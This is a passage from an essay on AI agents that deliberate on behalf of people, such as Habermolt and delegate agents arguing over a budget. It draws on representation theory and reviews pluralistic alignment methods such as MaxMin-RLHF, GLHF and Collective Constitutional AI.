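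Participants in a trial like this would have to put in a lot of effort. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI has made the mediator faster without reducing the work for everyone else, who must still read, write and return as the discussion develops. It proposes letting delegate agents deliberate for them.

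## AI agents that speak for people and groups

Suppose a delegate agent joins an online discussion of a data centre and writes that "people along the river are worried about their wells". The agent has passed on its user's opinion, but it has also told everyone, including the people along the river, that those people are a group with a shared concern. Human spokespeople do this all the time, and political theorists have described how in some detail.

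### How a spokesperson helps create a group

In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Hanna Pitkin defined representing people as acting in their interest and in a way that responds to them. Saward (2006), in *The Representative Claim*, objects that this takes the people and their interests as given. He argues that nobody can observe a district's interests directly, so anyone who speaks for the district first has to portray it. Theorists call this view constructivism. *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* traces it back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a people exists only when a sovereign represents it.

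Saward divides a representative claim into five parts. A maker tells an audience that a subject stands for an object, which is a selective portrayal of a referent. For example, a campaign group (the maker) might present its chair (the subject) to the council (the audience) as the voice of "hard-working families paying for Big Tech" (the object). The referent is the town's actual population, which includes people this description leaves out, such as pensioners and people who hope to work on the site.

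A claim to represent people can fail if they reject how it portrays them. At the 2005 British election, the Conservative leader Michael Howard portrayed voters as deeply concerned about immigration, but Saward thinks many of them didn't accept this portrayal. A claim can also succeed without a mandate. In *What's going on in representation?*, Saward quotes the singer Bono, who said in 2004 that he represented many people in Africa with no voice, though "they haven't asked me to represent them". Saward thinks such a claim can draw attention to neglected needs, silence the people who have them, or do both.

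People can also answer a claim about themselves, which Saward calls "reading back", so even an unwelcome description gives them something to object to. For example, a retired nurse who has been counted among "hard-working families" can stand up at a council meeting and say that the label doesn't fit her and that her problem is the noise.

Lisa Disch, a political scientist and city council member in Ann Arbor, Michigan, is another leading constructivist. Democracy Paradox's interview *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership* (2022) describes a tension between wanting to control representatives, as delegates who do what we would do, and wanting them to be creative, which can bring out things in us that we had not seen. Her book *Making Constituencies* discusses researchers who worry that organisations now target existing groups with superficial appeals and avoid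 the harder work of forging a constituency.

Constructivism is better at explaining how representative claims work than at explaining which of them are fair. Saward says that such a claim is in principle neither good nor bad. But spokespeople don't create groups out of nothing, so their portraits of a group can be wrong. People can check a portrait against facts that don't depend on who speaks for the group, such as whether a member's well has run dry.

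Members have a harder time checking what a spokesperson says on their behalf when the spokesperson is an AI model. A company or an organiser writes the instructions and the model supplies the words, but neither has to live among the members afterwards. Nobody can heckle the model or vote it out. A member can reject its claim only if she learns what it said, has somewhere to object, and can get the group's position changed.

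### Habermolt

*Habermolt* is a public website on which AI agents deliberate for their users. An agent interviews its user and saves what it learns in a written memory, which it draws on in every later discussion. At intervals the user sets, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those where it judges that it knows her well enough to speak for her. She doesn't need to be present, or even know that the discussion exists. She can also send the agent to a particular discussion, in which case it interviews her about the topic first.

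Each agent writes a short opinion for its user and can read the other agents' opinions, but the agents do not argue back and forth. If an agent judges that an important position is missing, it can draft a statement for the whole group. All the agents rank the drafts, and the site picks a winner by comparing drafts in pairs. When a new draft arrives, the site places it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents update them. The group's official position can therefore change overnight without any member doing anything.

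A user can edit her agent's memory, opinions, rankings and drafts at any time, and the site then recalculates the result. Each week, a language model picks the one thing her agent did that seems most likely to misrepresent her, and the site emails her about it.

The site had hosted 140 discussions and 2,404 opinions from 159 agents when the paper appeared in May 2026. Of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site, only eight had revised one. Many of the others may have been content with what their agents wrote, but the data don't distinguish them from users who never looked. If a user corrects her agent's memory, the opinions it has already submitted stay the same unless she finds and changes each one, which takes more work the more opinions the agent has submitted.

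More opinions may have needed correcting. Opinions that agents wrote from memory had an average similarity of 0.745 to others in the same discussion (1 means identical), compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions. Opinions from agents that users ran elsewhere, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar (0.747).

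The interview figure comes from only 33 opinions, and people who complete an interview may already hold more unusual views. A shared writing style also inflates scores like these, as Schaeffer and colleagues found with metaphors. Still, 36 people are unlikely to have independently wanted to open with that phrase. In Disch's terms, these users had neither control nor creativity. Where the memory contained little relevant information, the model probably filled in a view of its own.

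The paper also compares the site's group statements with those from nine other methods and finds the site's the most representative. Two language models, not the users, judged this from the agents' profiles and opinions. Their verdicts differed widely on a simpler method, in which one AI read all the opinions and wrote a specific proposal. The proposal suited the agents better than an ordinary AI summary in 26% of one model's clear verdicts and 87% of the other's. This disagreement weakens the paper's conclusion that a statement has to be vague for everyone to recognise it as their own.

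### Agents that argue over a budget

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), the agents argue with one another. Each agent interviews the person it represents and then joins a group discussion under an alias, sending one message per round. A separate AI drafts the group's policy and revises it as the discussion goes on.

The researchers began by asking agents for simulated people to write rules for large groups of AI agents. In 1,000 discussions, the agents agreed at the earliest point at which the process allowed them to stop. That is suspiciously easy, so the researchers switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, in which a group divides a fixed budget among four priorities. They measured a person's influence by how similar the group's final budget was to the one she wanted:

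similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

If she wants to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group gives each priority 25, the differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15. They add up to 40, so the similarity is 80.

In 5,947 discussions, again with simulated people, agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or give a figure for the budget they wanted. Exaggerated figures worked less well than honest ones. Agents that spoke later did better, as did those running on Claude Opus 5, while those running on Mistral Large did worse than the rest. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference. A resident or developer who knows how to instruct an agent, or can pay for a better one, could therefore get more of what they want.

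The researchers then had 746 American adults try three processes each, in random order.

| Process | Who speaks for the participant | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | She does, among four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Delegate agent | Her agent, among other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | Nobody, because one AI interviews her and writes the policy | 6.1 |

Anthis and colleagues report that delegate agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, based on the questionnaire people filled in after each process. The paper's effect sizes imply that the agents closed 58% of the gap on the final side-by-side comparison and 40% on the ratings people gave during the process. The agents closed 82% of the gap in fairness, and the remaining difference was not significant.

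Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, and differences in perceived accuracy explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction. People seem to value taking part for its own sake. One participant felt her short interview had left her with "no agency", and another wrote, "my agent was steamrolled".

However, "direct discussion" here meant being the only human among AI agents, and some participants struggled to keep up with them. Nobody took part in a discussion with other people. When asked whether they would prefer an agent or a discussion with other humans, participants split evenly.

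### Speaking for people who are absent

An agent can also speak for one group in another group's discussion. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) recorded three Chinese students in Japan discussing how to prevent conflicts in an international dormitory. They gave the transcript, the students' proposals and their self-introductions to a model, which then spoke for the three while groups of Japanese students worked on the same problem. The agent had to say when it was guessing about something the Chinese students had not discussed. Other Japanese students read the same material as a document instead.

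Attitudes improved in both conditions. The abstract says the agent reduced anxiety more and did more to help the Japanese students see the other side's point of view, but neither difference was statistically significant. With 17 Japanese students, the experiment could have detected only large differences.

The study is more useful for what the Chinese students thought of their spokesperson. Two of them checked all 30 of its replies. One accepted 29 and the other 28, as things the group had said or that they agreed with. The rejected replies included one that mixed up two students' lives and one that introduced a cultural conflict nobody had mentioned. This is a good record, but the students read the replies only after the experiment, too late to correct the agent in front of its audience.

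Interviews with the Japanese students suggest that a spokesperson can draw attention away from the people it represents. Several who used the agent saw it as a collective representative and gave little thought to the individuals, while most of those who read the document could picture them. Three of the nine agent users relied on the agent to think about the Chinese students' side. Agent users were also more likely to feel that the two groups had met as equals (seven of nine, compared with four of eight readers). Three readers noticed that the Chinese students were in a weaker position, as guests in someone else's country. This pattern resembles the irony of harmony, although the numbers are far too small to show that the agent caused it.

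*Agora* lets users draft compromise policies and hear from individuals in their own voices. Each figure on its screen represents one of 90 real people whom an AI interviewed about their lives and opinions. When a user revises her draft, a model predicts how much each person would support it and plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person's own words that fit the prediction.

The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82% of the time, which means that the system put about 16 of the 90 on the wrong side of an issue. That figure covers only the two policies the interviewees had voted on. Nobody checked the predictions for the thousands of drafts that users might write. The interviewees had no way to review what the system claimed about them, and they never saw which of their words it used as evidence.

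Users who saw only the predicted scores, without the voices explaining people's reasons, learned to write for a high score. One described trying to "convolute the statement" until it upset nobody. Their drafts got about the same predicted support as those of users who heard the voices, roughly 70% to 75%. An organiser who looked only at the scores would think both groups had understood the public equally well.

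### When a model plays a member of a group

GroupEnvoy and Agora start from what particular people said. Telling a model to answer as "a farmer in Ohio" or "a Muslim woman" is much easier but works less well. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2025), Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson tested four models on 16 identities with 3,200 participants. They compared the models' answers with group members' own answers and with outsiders' imitations of them. The models' answers were often closer to the imitations. People rarely state their identity when they write, so a model learns a good deal about a group from text written by outsiders.

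Simulated groups also vary too little. James Bisbee and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT answer political survey questions as different Americans. The averages were close to those in a real survey, but the answers were less spread out, and small changes to the prompt altered them. If 60% of a county's farmers oppose a data centre and a model gives every simulated farmer the most likely answer, all the simulated farmers will oppose it, and the 40% who might have accepted it on conditions will be missing from the results.

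Discussion between agents can then remove the remaining differences. Amir Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024) set up debates between agents instructed to argue as Republicans or Democrats, and the agents drifted towards the model's own leanings. When the researchers trained the model to lean a different way, the agents drifted that way instead, which is strong evidence that the model's leanings caused the drift. Anthis and colleagues also cite work in which groups of interacting agents developed biases that none of them had alone. An organiser could easily mistake such agents' convergence for a compromise.

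Richer information about people reduces these errors. Wang and colleagues found that giving the model a name typical of a group, instead of the group's label, made its answers less like an outsider's. Sampling answers more randomly made them more varied, but neither change removed the problem. Suhong Moon and colleagues (2024) gave models a long life story to start from, which brought the spread of simulated answers up to 18% closer to that of real ones. Anthis and colleagues built their simulated people this way.

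Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024) went furthest, interviewing 1,052 Americans for two hours each. Agents built from the transcripts predicted each person's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the person repeated them two weeks later. If someone repeated 80% of her answers, her agent would get 68% right. The agents' accuracy also varied less across racial and political groups than the accuracy of agents built from demographic labels. *Agora* adapted its interviewer from this project.

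Most of these studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a stronger model and a longer profile evidently aren't enough, because Habermolt's agents wrote alike in 2026 even though most had substantial memories. The interviews were also used to predict what people already think, and nobody has shown that an agent can predict what a person would come to want after several months in a group.

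### One agent each or one for everybody

Agents that work for different people already interact in ordinary software. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) notes that several people's agents can add food to one DoorDash order. It also cites a projection that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would write more than 20% of public code changes on GitHub by the end of 2026. Agents that deliberate for people are much rarer. Habermolt, for example, has 159.

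Paliskara and colleagues compared teams of agents, one for each user, with a single agent that served everyone. They tested five models in 77 scenarios where users competed for something, such as computing time or a doctor's appointments. The table shows how close Claude Opus 5 came to the best possible result in three of the four settings.

| Task | One shared agent | One agent each, able to exchange messages | Separate agents after the best fix |
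|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the shared agent with four or eight users |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Booking urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 95% |

Separate agents failed in different ways. In the computing task, the share of agents that ever acted fell as teams grew, from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16 with Claude Sonnet 5. Adding a leader told to rank the jobs by value helped a great deal. The clinic's agents mostly needed firmer instructions to book a patient the same day instead of offering alternatives.

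The fourth setting is the closest to politics. Groups shared a food order or a booking, and one member had a special request, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. A shared agent met the request about twice as often as separate agents did. The message about the request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but only 47% to 67% of the time did that agent have it in view when ordering. Agents also overrode one another's choices in about 70% of cases. When the researchers reran failed cases with Opus 5, 46% succeeded without any change, and 73% succeeded once the software blocked orders until the agent had read its messages.

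If an agent signed a joint statement before reading a well owner's demand, that demand could get lost in the same way. Requiring agents to read every objection before they sign would take little effort and is probably worth doing on any site like Habermolt.

None of this shows that a town should have one agent, because each scenario had a correct answer. The researchers had fixed what every job was worth or which request counted. The town's residents disagree about whether clean wells matter more than low bills. A shared agent would have to settle that question, and whoever writes its instructions would be making a representative claim for the whole town. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, point out that most current systems are built to satisfy one dominant user, which is a poor starting point for serving residents who disagree.

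### Do people who delegate stop changing their minds?

The best argument for delegate agents is that most people would otherwise have no say at all. The nurse who works nights could give one interview, and her agent could then join fifty discussions. Agents that write under aliases and take turns also avoid some unfairness, since people with higher status often speak more in human groups. This helps quiet people only if the agents are otherwise equal, and Anthis and colleagues found that longer messages and stubbornness bring extra influence. A site could limit message length, but it is harder to compensate for a user who tells her agent very little, because the model may then fill in her opinions.

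The main objection is that people who stay away from a discussion do not revise what they want. The budget experiment supports this less than one might expect. Participants changed their own budgets by an average of 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them and by 15.4 when they spoke themselves, a significant but small difference. But they had just given an interview and they rated the discussion as it happened, so they were not fully absent. Some of the change may also be ordinary inconsistency, since no group answered twice with nothing in between. Moving money between four priorities that someone else has listed is also much easier than discovering a new one.

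*Habermolt* comes closer to removing users from the discussion altogether. The paper says it cannot tell whether this changes what they want, because when a user edits an opinion, the site does not record whether the agent misrepresented her or she changed her mind. Pressly's *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human* observes that research on AI and democracy has paid relatively little attention to the experience of being a citizen, which delegation removes.

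How much this matters depends on what stage a group has reached. If residents have argued for a year and only need to vote on a settled demand, a member loses very little by having an agent that knows her answer speak for her. The women in Sarachild's meetings would have lost a great deal. An agent for the woman who resented staying at home could have reported her resentment accurately every week, but she would never have talked with the woman who resented going out to work, and neither would have found out that they might have the same problem.

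An agent could partly make up for this by telling its user other people's reasons. It might tell her that four people downstream are worried about their wells, and ask whether she is too or would like to meet them. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of users such reports and the other half a plain record of what their agents did, then comparing how many in each group change their demands or contact one another. Habermolt already sends a weekly email, so it would only have to change the email's contents.

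## How pluralistic alignment decides which groups count

Few people have a delegate agent, but many use a general assistant. A company trains that assistant once and gives it to people who want opposite things, such as a resident fighting a data centre and a neighbour who hopes to work there. To serve both, researchers in pluralistic alignment have to decide whose differences the assistant should reflect. They usually decide by choosing a population to survey or a list of groups before they start.

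### What averaging hides

Companies commonly train assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A reward model learns to give each answer a score that predicts these choices, and the developers then train the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The standard formula linking scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model:

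P(a rater prefers A to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of capping electricity bills to one against it. Under the formula, the first answer then scores about 0.4 higher. But the scores would be the same whether 60% of raters firmly wanted a cap and 40% firmly opposed it, or everybody was unsure and picked the first answer three times out of five. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous comparisons cannot distinguish lasting disagreement from this kind of wavering. Asking the same person the same question twice can distinguish them, and developers could easily do that for at least some questions.

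The next stage of training can remove the disagreement altogether. An assistant trained only to maximise its score would argue for the cap every time. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a view with 50.1% support would be given in every answer. In practice, developers penalise the assistant for moving too far from how it behaved before this stage, which preserves some variety.

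Small groups do worst when a single reward model is trained on every group's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that such a model fits an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much of the data each group supplied. In one experiment, GPT-4 played two groups of raters with different tastes. When the groups were equal in size, one reward model predicted 67% of the first group's choices and 70% of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, the model predicted 72% of the first group's choices and 42% of the second's, which is worse than random guessing.

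Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) note in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that when users' preferences differ, averaging them is not generally guaranteed to please users even on average. One reason is that a choice between two answers records which one a person prefers but not how much she cares, so sixty people with a slight preference will outvote forty who can no longer afford their bills.

### Three forms of pluralism

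Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three things that a developer could aim for instead.

A model has Overton pluralism if it presents all the reasonable answers to a question. (The Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time.) An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. A model has steerable pluralism if it can answer faithfully from a perspective that the user or developer specifies, such as a religion, a school of philosophy or a group of people. It has distributional pluralism if it gives each answer as often as a reference population would. For a question x, an answer y and a population G, that means:

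P(model answers y to x) ≈ P(a member of G answers y to x)

| Form | How the model might answer "Should the county allow the data centre?" | What somebody has to choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the cases for a ban, for conditions and for approval | Whom to survey, and how much support makes an answer reasonable |
| Steerable | Answers as a farmer would, or as a commuter would | The list of perspectives |
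| Distributional | Favours a ban in 30% of its answers if 30% of residents do | The reference population |

Overton pluralism depends least on groups, because the model can present a view without knowing who holds it. But the choice of population can still affect which views are included. Suppose 2,000 of a county's 100,000 residents want protection for their wells. They make up 2% of the county, so a 5% threshold would exclude their view. If they all live in river townships with a total of 10,000 people, they make up 20% of that population and would pass the same threshold.

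Steerable pluralism requires the developer to have a list of attributes, and Sorensen and colleagues warn that broad attributes invite stereotypes. Measuring distributional pluralism requires a target population. They ask what that population should be for a general product like ChatGPT, but do not answer. They see its main use in simulating surveys and populations, where the researcher has already chosen the population.

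*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) surveyed 70 works, 29 of which stated both an aim and a real human group to judge it by. These 29 works covered 38 combinations of aim and group. In 31 of those combinations, researchers divided people by country, region, or demographic attributes such as age. No study tested whether a model covers the reasonable views within a particular country or subgroup. The survey's rules partly explain why geographic and demographic groups were so common, since they mostly excluded groups that an algorithm had inferred from the data.

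### A group that is not on the list

In an invented example, a data centre has raised electricity bills for half of 100 urban residents and half of 100 rural residents. Of those with higher bills, 90% want a cap on bills, compared with 10% of the others.

| Residents who want a cap | Bills have risen | Bills have not risen | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Rural | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
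| All | 90 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

A developer who conditions a model on "urban" or "rural" will find that both groups are evenly divided. A steerable model can accurately report that rural and urban residents are divided in the same way, and a distributional model can match both groups exactly. The developer would conclude that the groups don't conflict, which is true of these two. But the constituency that matters here is people with higher bills, who differ from everyone else by 80 percentage points and aren't on the developer's list of groups.

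Overton pluralism works better, because the model would include the case for a cap, since half the residents want one. But a resident would not learn from the model that nearly everyone whose bill has risen agrees with her.

The 50–50 split depends on bills having risen for the same share of rural and urban residents. The gap in support between the two groups is 0.8 times the gap in the share whose bills rose. If bills had risen for 60% of rural residents and 40% of urban ones, 58% of rural residents and 42% of urban ones would support a cap. A developer would probably call that a mild rural–urban divide and train a "rural" voice that leans towards a cap, even though bills didn't rise for 40% of rural residents and nearly all of them oppose a cap.

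Collecting more of the same data does not help. A model could predict that 10% of people with higher bills want a cap and 90% of the others do, the exact reverse of the truth for these two hidden groups, and still match the urban, rural and overall figures perfectly. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar invented case to show that a good overall fit can hide large errors.

*Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment*, a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), makes the argument more formally. When subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons cannot reveal both who is in each subgroup and what its members want, whatever the sample size. The paper simulates two subgroups with opposite preferences about five attributes of an answer. A single model fitted to everyone gave almost no weight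 to any attribute, because the opposing preferences cancelled out. Its mean squared error was 0.008 overall and 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups, about eight times as large. If these are errors in predicted probabilities, the model was typically off by about 9 percentage points overall and about 25 within a subgroup.

In a second simulation, the ratio of subgroup error to overall error grew from 1.08 when the subgroups were alike to 4.32 when they differed most. Real groups are rarely exact opposites, so the first simulation's result is close to a worst case.

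The paper proposes that anyone who claims to have aligned a model pluralistically should disclose which subgroups the data contain, how well the model fits each, how much the data leave undetermined, and how far the results depend on the assumed mix of subgroups. These disclosures would catch a model that fails a group its developers have thought of. But in the example, a developer who reported the fit for urban and rural residents would still overlook the same group, however good the disclosure was.

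### Training for the worst-served group

MaxMin-RLHF, the method that Chakraborty and colleagues propose, replaces the average with the egalitarian rule that a society should do as well as possible by whoever is worst off. Its objective is to find the model π that maximises

min over groups u of E[r_u(π)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here E[r_u(π)] is the average reward that the model's answers earn from group u's own reward model. The last term is the penalty for moving away from the starting model π_ref, and β sets its size. Training takes four steps:

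1. The researchers decide how many groups there are and set up a reward model for each.
2. An algorithm assigns every rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices.
3. It retrains each reward model on the raters assigned to it, then repeats steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.
4. The assistant trains in small steps. At each one, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest reward and adjusts the assistant in that group's favour.

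In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the preference data favoured cheerful film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced cheerful reviews that were too long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were cheerful and short. This conflict was fairly easy to resolve, since a review can be both. In a larger test with Tulu2-7B, an open model, GPT-4 compared the trained versions with the original on 50 prompts. On one dataset, ordinary RLHF with a ten-to-one majority won 55% of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. MaxMin-RLHF won 57.5% and 60%.

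The algorithm sorted every simulated rater into the correct group within four rounds. But Chakraborty and colleagues had created the groups themselves and set the number of groups to two in the algorithm. With real raters, the algorithm would determine who belongs together, while the developers would still choose the number of groups and the questions.

Maximising the lowest reward can also be wasteful. Suppose one answer gives group A a reward of 0.40 and group B 0.50, and another gives them 0.35 and 0.90. MaxMin-RLHF picks the first, though it gives A only 0.05 more than the second and B 0.40 less. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024) instead minimise the largest shortfall between any group's reward and the best it could have had, which favours the second answer (*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*). Their rule seems better when some groups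 are hard to please whatever the model does.

In both methods, everyone ends up with the same model. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, take advantage of the fact that an assistant often knows something about its user. Their algorithm, GLHF, keeps a separate mix of answers for each group on a list. The groups can overlap, and a user who belongs to several gets a blend of their mixes. After each comparison, the algorithm updates the mixes of all the groups that the rater belongs to. They measure how well the model serves group k by its distortion:

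distortion = satisfaction of group k with its own best fixed mix / satisfaction of group k with the model

A distortion of 1 means the group could not do better with any single mix of answers. Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, with six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08 with GLHF and 1.28 with a standard method that learns from the whole population and gives everybody the same mix. Choosing among the coffees at random gave that group a distortion of 1.12, which was also better than the standard method.

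The algorithm needs the list of groups before training begins. Brodkey and colleagues set aside a tenth of the ratings, looked at them, and chose the groups by judgement. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it means the people who picked the groups had already seen how tastes differed.

None of these objectives would help the 200 residents if the groups listed were "urban" and "rural". A resident counts as satisfied if she gets the answer she agrees with. Half of each group will be satisfied however often the model argues for a cap, so MaxMin-RLHF has nothing to improve. GLHF's measure of distortion would be a perfect 1, because no fixed mix could satisfy more than half of either group. If the groups were "bills have risen" and "bills have not risen", the best mix for each group would satisfy 90% of it, and a model that satisfied half would have a distortion of 1.8. GLHF could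 then reach 90% for both by arguing for a cap to one group and against it to the other. That would suit people who want help with a letter, but it would be a bad way to explain the bill to them.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Another approach is to ask the public for rules instead of ratings. Constitutional AI, a training method developed at Anthropic, uses a list of principles called a constitution. A model compares pairs of answers and chooses the one that better fits a principle, and these choices replace human judgements about which answers are harmful. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution for the company's models, but in *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) had members of the public write one.

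The researchers chose American adults as their public. A survey company recruited 1,002 people to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but not by race, which its software did not track. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because such people had given unusable answers in a pilot. In March 2023, only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT, so this filter may have excluded a large minority.

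Participants voted on statements using the platform Polis, starting with 21 supplied by the researchers. Everyone had to vote on 30 statements before adding their own. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they thought a constitution could not achieve, which left 275. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity", for example, because the model had no means of reporting anything.

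Polis sorted the participants by their votes into two clusters, one almost twice as large as the other, and scored each statement by multiplying its support in one cluster by its support in the other. The researchers kept the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's constitution. The cut-off was therefore a score of 0.723, which a statement can reach with just over 85% support in each cluster. They merged similar statements by hand and reworded them as instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions.

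About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on it did as well as the other model on language and mathematics, and showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. But its answers to political survey questions matched Americans' opinions slightly less well, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to answer more often, which is a reasonable way to respond to a request to be impartial.

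The researchers chose which public to consult, the survey company's software limited how they could balance the sample, and an algorithm found the two opinion groups after the voting. Nobody named these groups in advance, which avoids the problem of a fixed list. But Huang and colleagues decided not to compare the votes of different demographic groups, because they wanted to protect participants' privacy and avoid claiming to speak for anyone. Their analysis therefore cannot show whether, for example, older or poorer participants lost most of the close votes.

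*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The objection holds for a minority spread across both clusters, but not for the smaller cluster, which Polis's scoring protects. If 5% of the people in each cluster were well owners who all rejected a statement that everybody else accepted, the statement would score 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, and easily make it into the constitution.

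Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, class the project as consultation because participants gave their views but had no power over the final models. They report that Anthropic adopted only one of the publicly voted principles in its later models. This criticism is more damaging because choosing the groups well matters less if the company can ignore what they say.

### In defence of fixed categories

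A list of groups drawn up in advance is easy to criticise, but developers have good reasons to keep one.

The main reason to use predefined groups is that unequal treatment is hard to see without them. Huang and colleagues found that the public's constitution reduced bias, but they could report this only because the test came with nine predefined categories, including disability. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate a model's responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. A company that pooled these ratings would not know that its measure of toxicity depended on the share of men among its raters.

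Fixing the list beforehand also makes cheating harder. A company that could define the groups after seeing the results could nearly always find a division in which everybody looked well served, as the urban and rural residents did. Recognised categories also help people contest bad treatment. A blind user can say that an assistant treats blind people badly, find others with the same complaint, and cite a law against it, whereas a user whom an algorithm has put in cluster 2 probably doesn't know she is in it. For minorities with a long history of mistreatment, it would be reckless to drop the category and hope that an algorithm rediscovers it.

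Defining groups by traits such as age or region is also practical. GLHF requires developers to know which groups a rater belongs to during training and which groups a user belongs to afterwards. They can ask about these traits in a standard form and compare the answers with a census.

These arguments support using demographic categories to check a model, but not assuming that everyone in a category shares one view. Ali and colleagues measured agreement within groups on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement about toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 in every group, so the average rating from Black or conservative raters is a poor guide to how any one of them would rate. Wu and Bodhwani likewise regard demographic labels as most defensible for defining and auditing a population, and warn against treating them as a group's standard opinion.

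A developer could also add a group such as "people whose electricity bills have risen" to the list without dropping age or gender, because the amount of data GLHF needs grows only slowly with the number of groups. For the same accuracy, a group that makes up 1% of users needs about ten times as many comparisons in total as one that makes up 10%. The harder part is realising that users should be asked about their bills.

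### Learning the groups from data

MaxMin-RLHF and the method of Chidambaram and colleagues both find groups without using group labels, by clustering people who make similar choices. Chidambaram and colleagues prove, for a simple model of preferences, that these groups cannot be identified from one comparison between two answers per person, however many people take part, but can be identified if each person makes one choice among three answers.

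An example shows why the third option helps. Suppose two towns are each choosing among a ban, approval with conditions, and full approval. In the first town, half the residents want a ban and half want full approval, with conditions as everybody's second choice. In the second, residents are spread evenly over all six possible rankings, so each option is the favourite of a third. Both towns split 50–50 on every pair of options. But if everyone picks a favourite from all three, approval with conditions gets no votes in the first town and a third of the votes in the second.

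Kim and colleagues work within this limit. They define a group as everyone who ranks the same answer first, use pairwise data to calculate how large or small each group could be, and train a model to give each group's favourite a share of its answers roughly in line with that range. The method needs no labels and gives a small majority much less than total control. But it considers only first choices, so it would not reflect that everybody in the first town could live with conditions.

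At least one of these methods would probably find the residents with higher bills if the raters compared answers about a cap. Sorting the 200 residents by that question puts 90 people with higher bills and 10 others on the same side, which is close to the actual group. If the raters compared answers for tone and length, the algorithm would find people who like short answers. Like Polis, it can only find divisions that the questions bring out, and developers are unlikely to ask about electricity bills before somebody has complained about them.

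An algorithm can also find clusters that predict choices well but don't match any real community, as Wu and Bodhwani note. They recommend checking whether a cluster reappears when the data is resampled, whether it predicts answers to new questions, and whether people recognise its description. Even a cluster that matches a real community can become outdated, because it describes people as they were when they rated the answers.

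Other researchers would not use groups at all. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Garbacea (2026) argues that training on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well, and that models should learn what each individual wants. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) provides some evidence that this improves prediction. Models more accurately predicted how someone would rate a text when given examples of that person's earlier ratings than when given their age, gender and similar attributes.

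A personal model would distinguish a rural resident whose bill has risen from one whose bill has not, which solves the problem of the missing category. But each of the 90 people with higher bills who want a cap would have a separate assistant with an accurate record of only that person's wishes. As with private complaints to a chatbot, none of these people would learn from their assistant that the other 89 exist.

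## Aligning AI when the groups themselves change

An assistant trained to serve particular groups can affect what their members want. The developer's description of a group may then go out of date, or it may become more accurate because members have changed to fit it.

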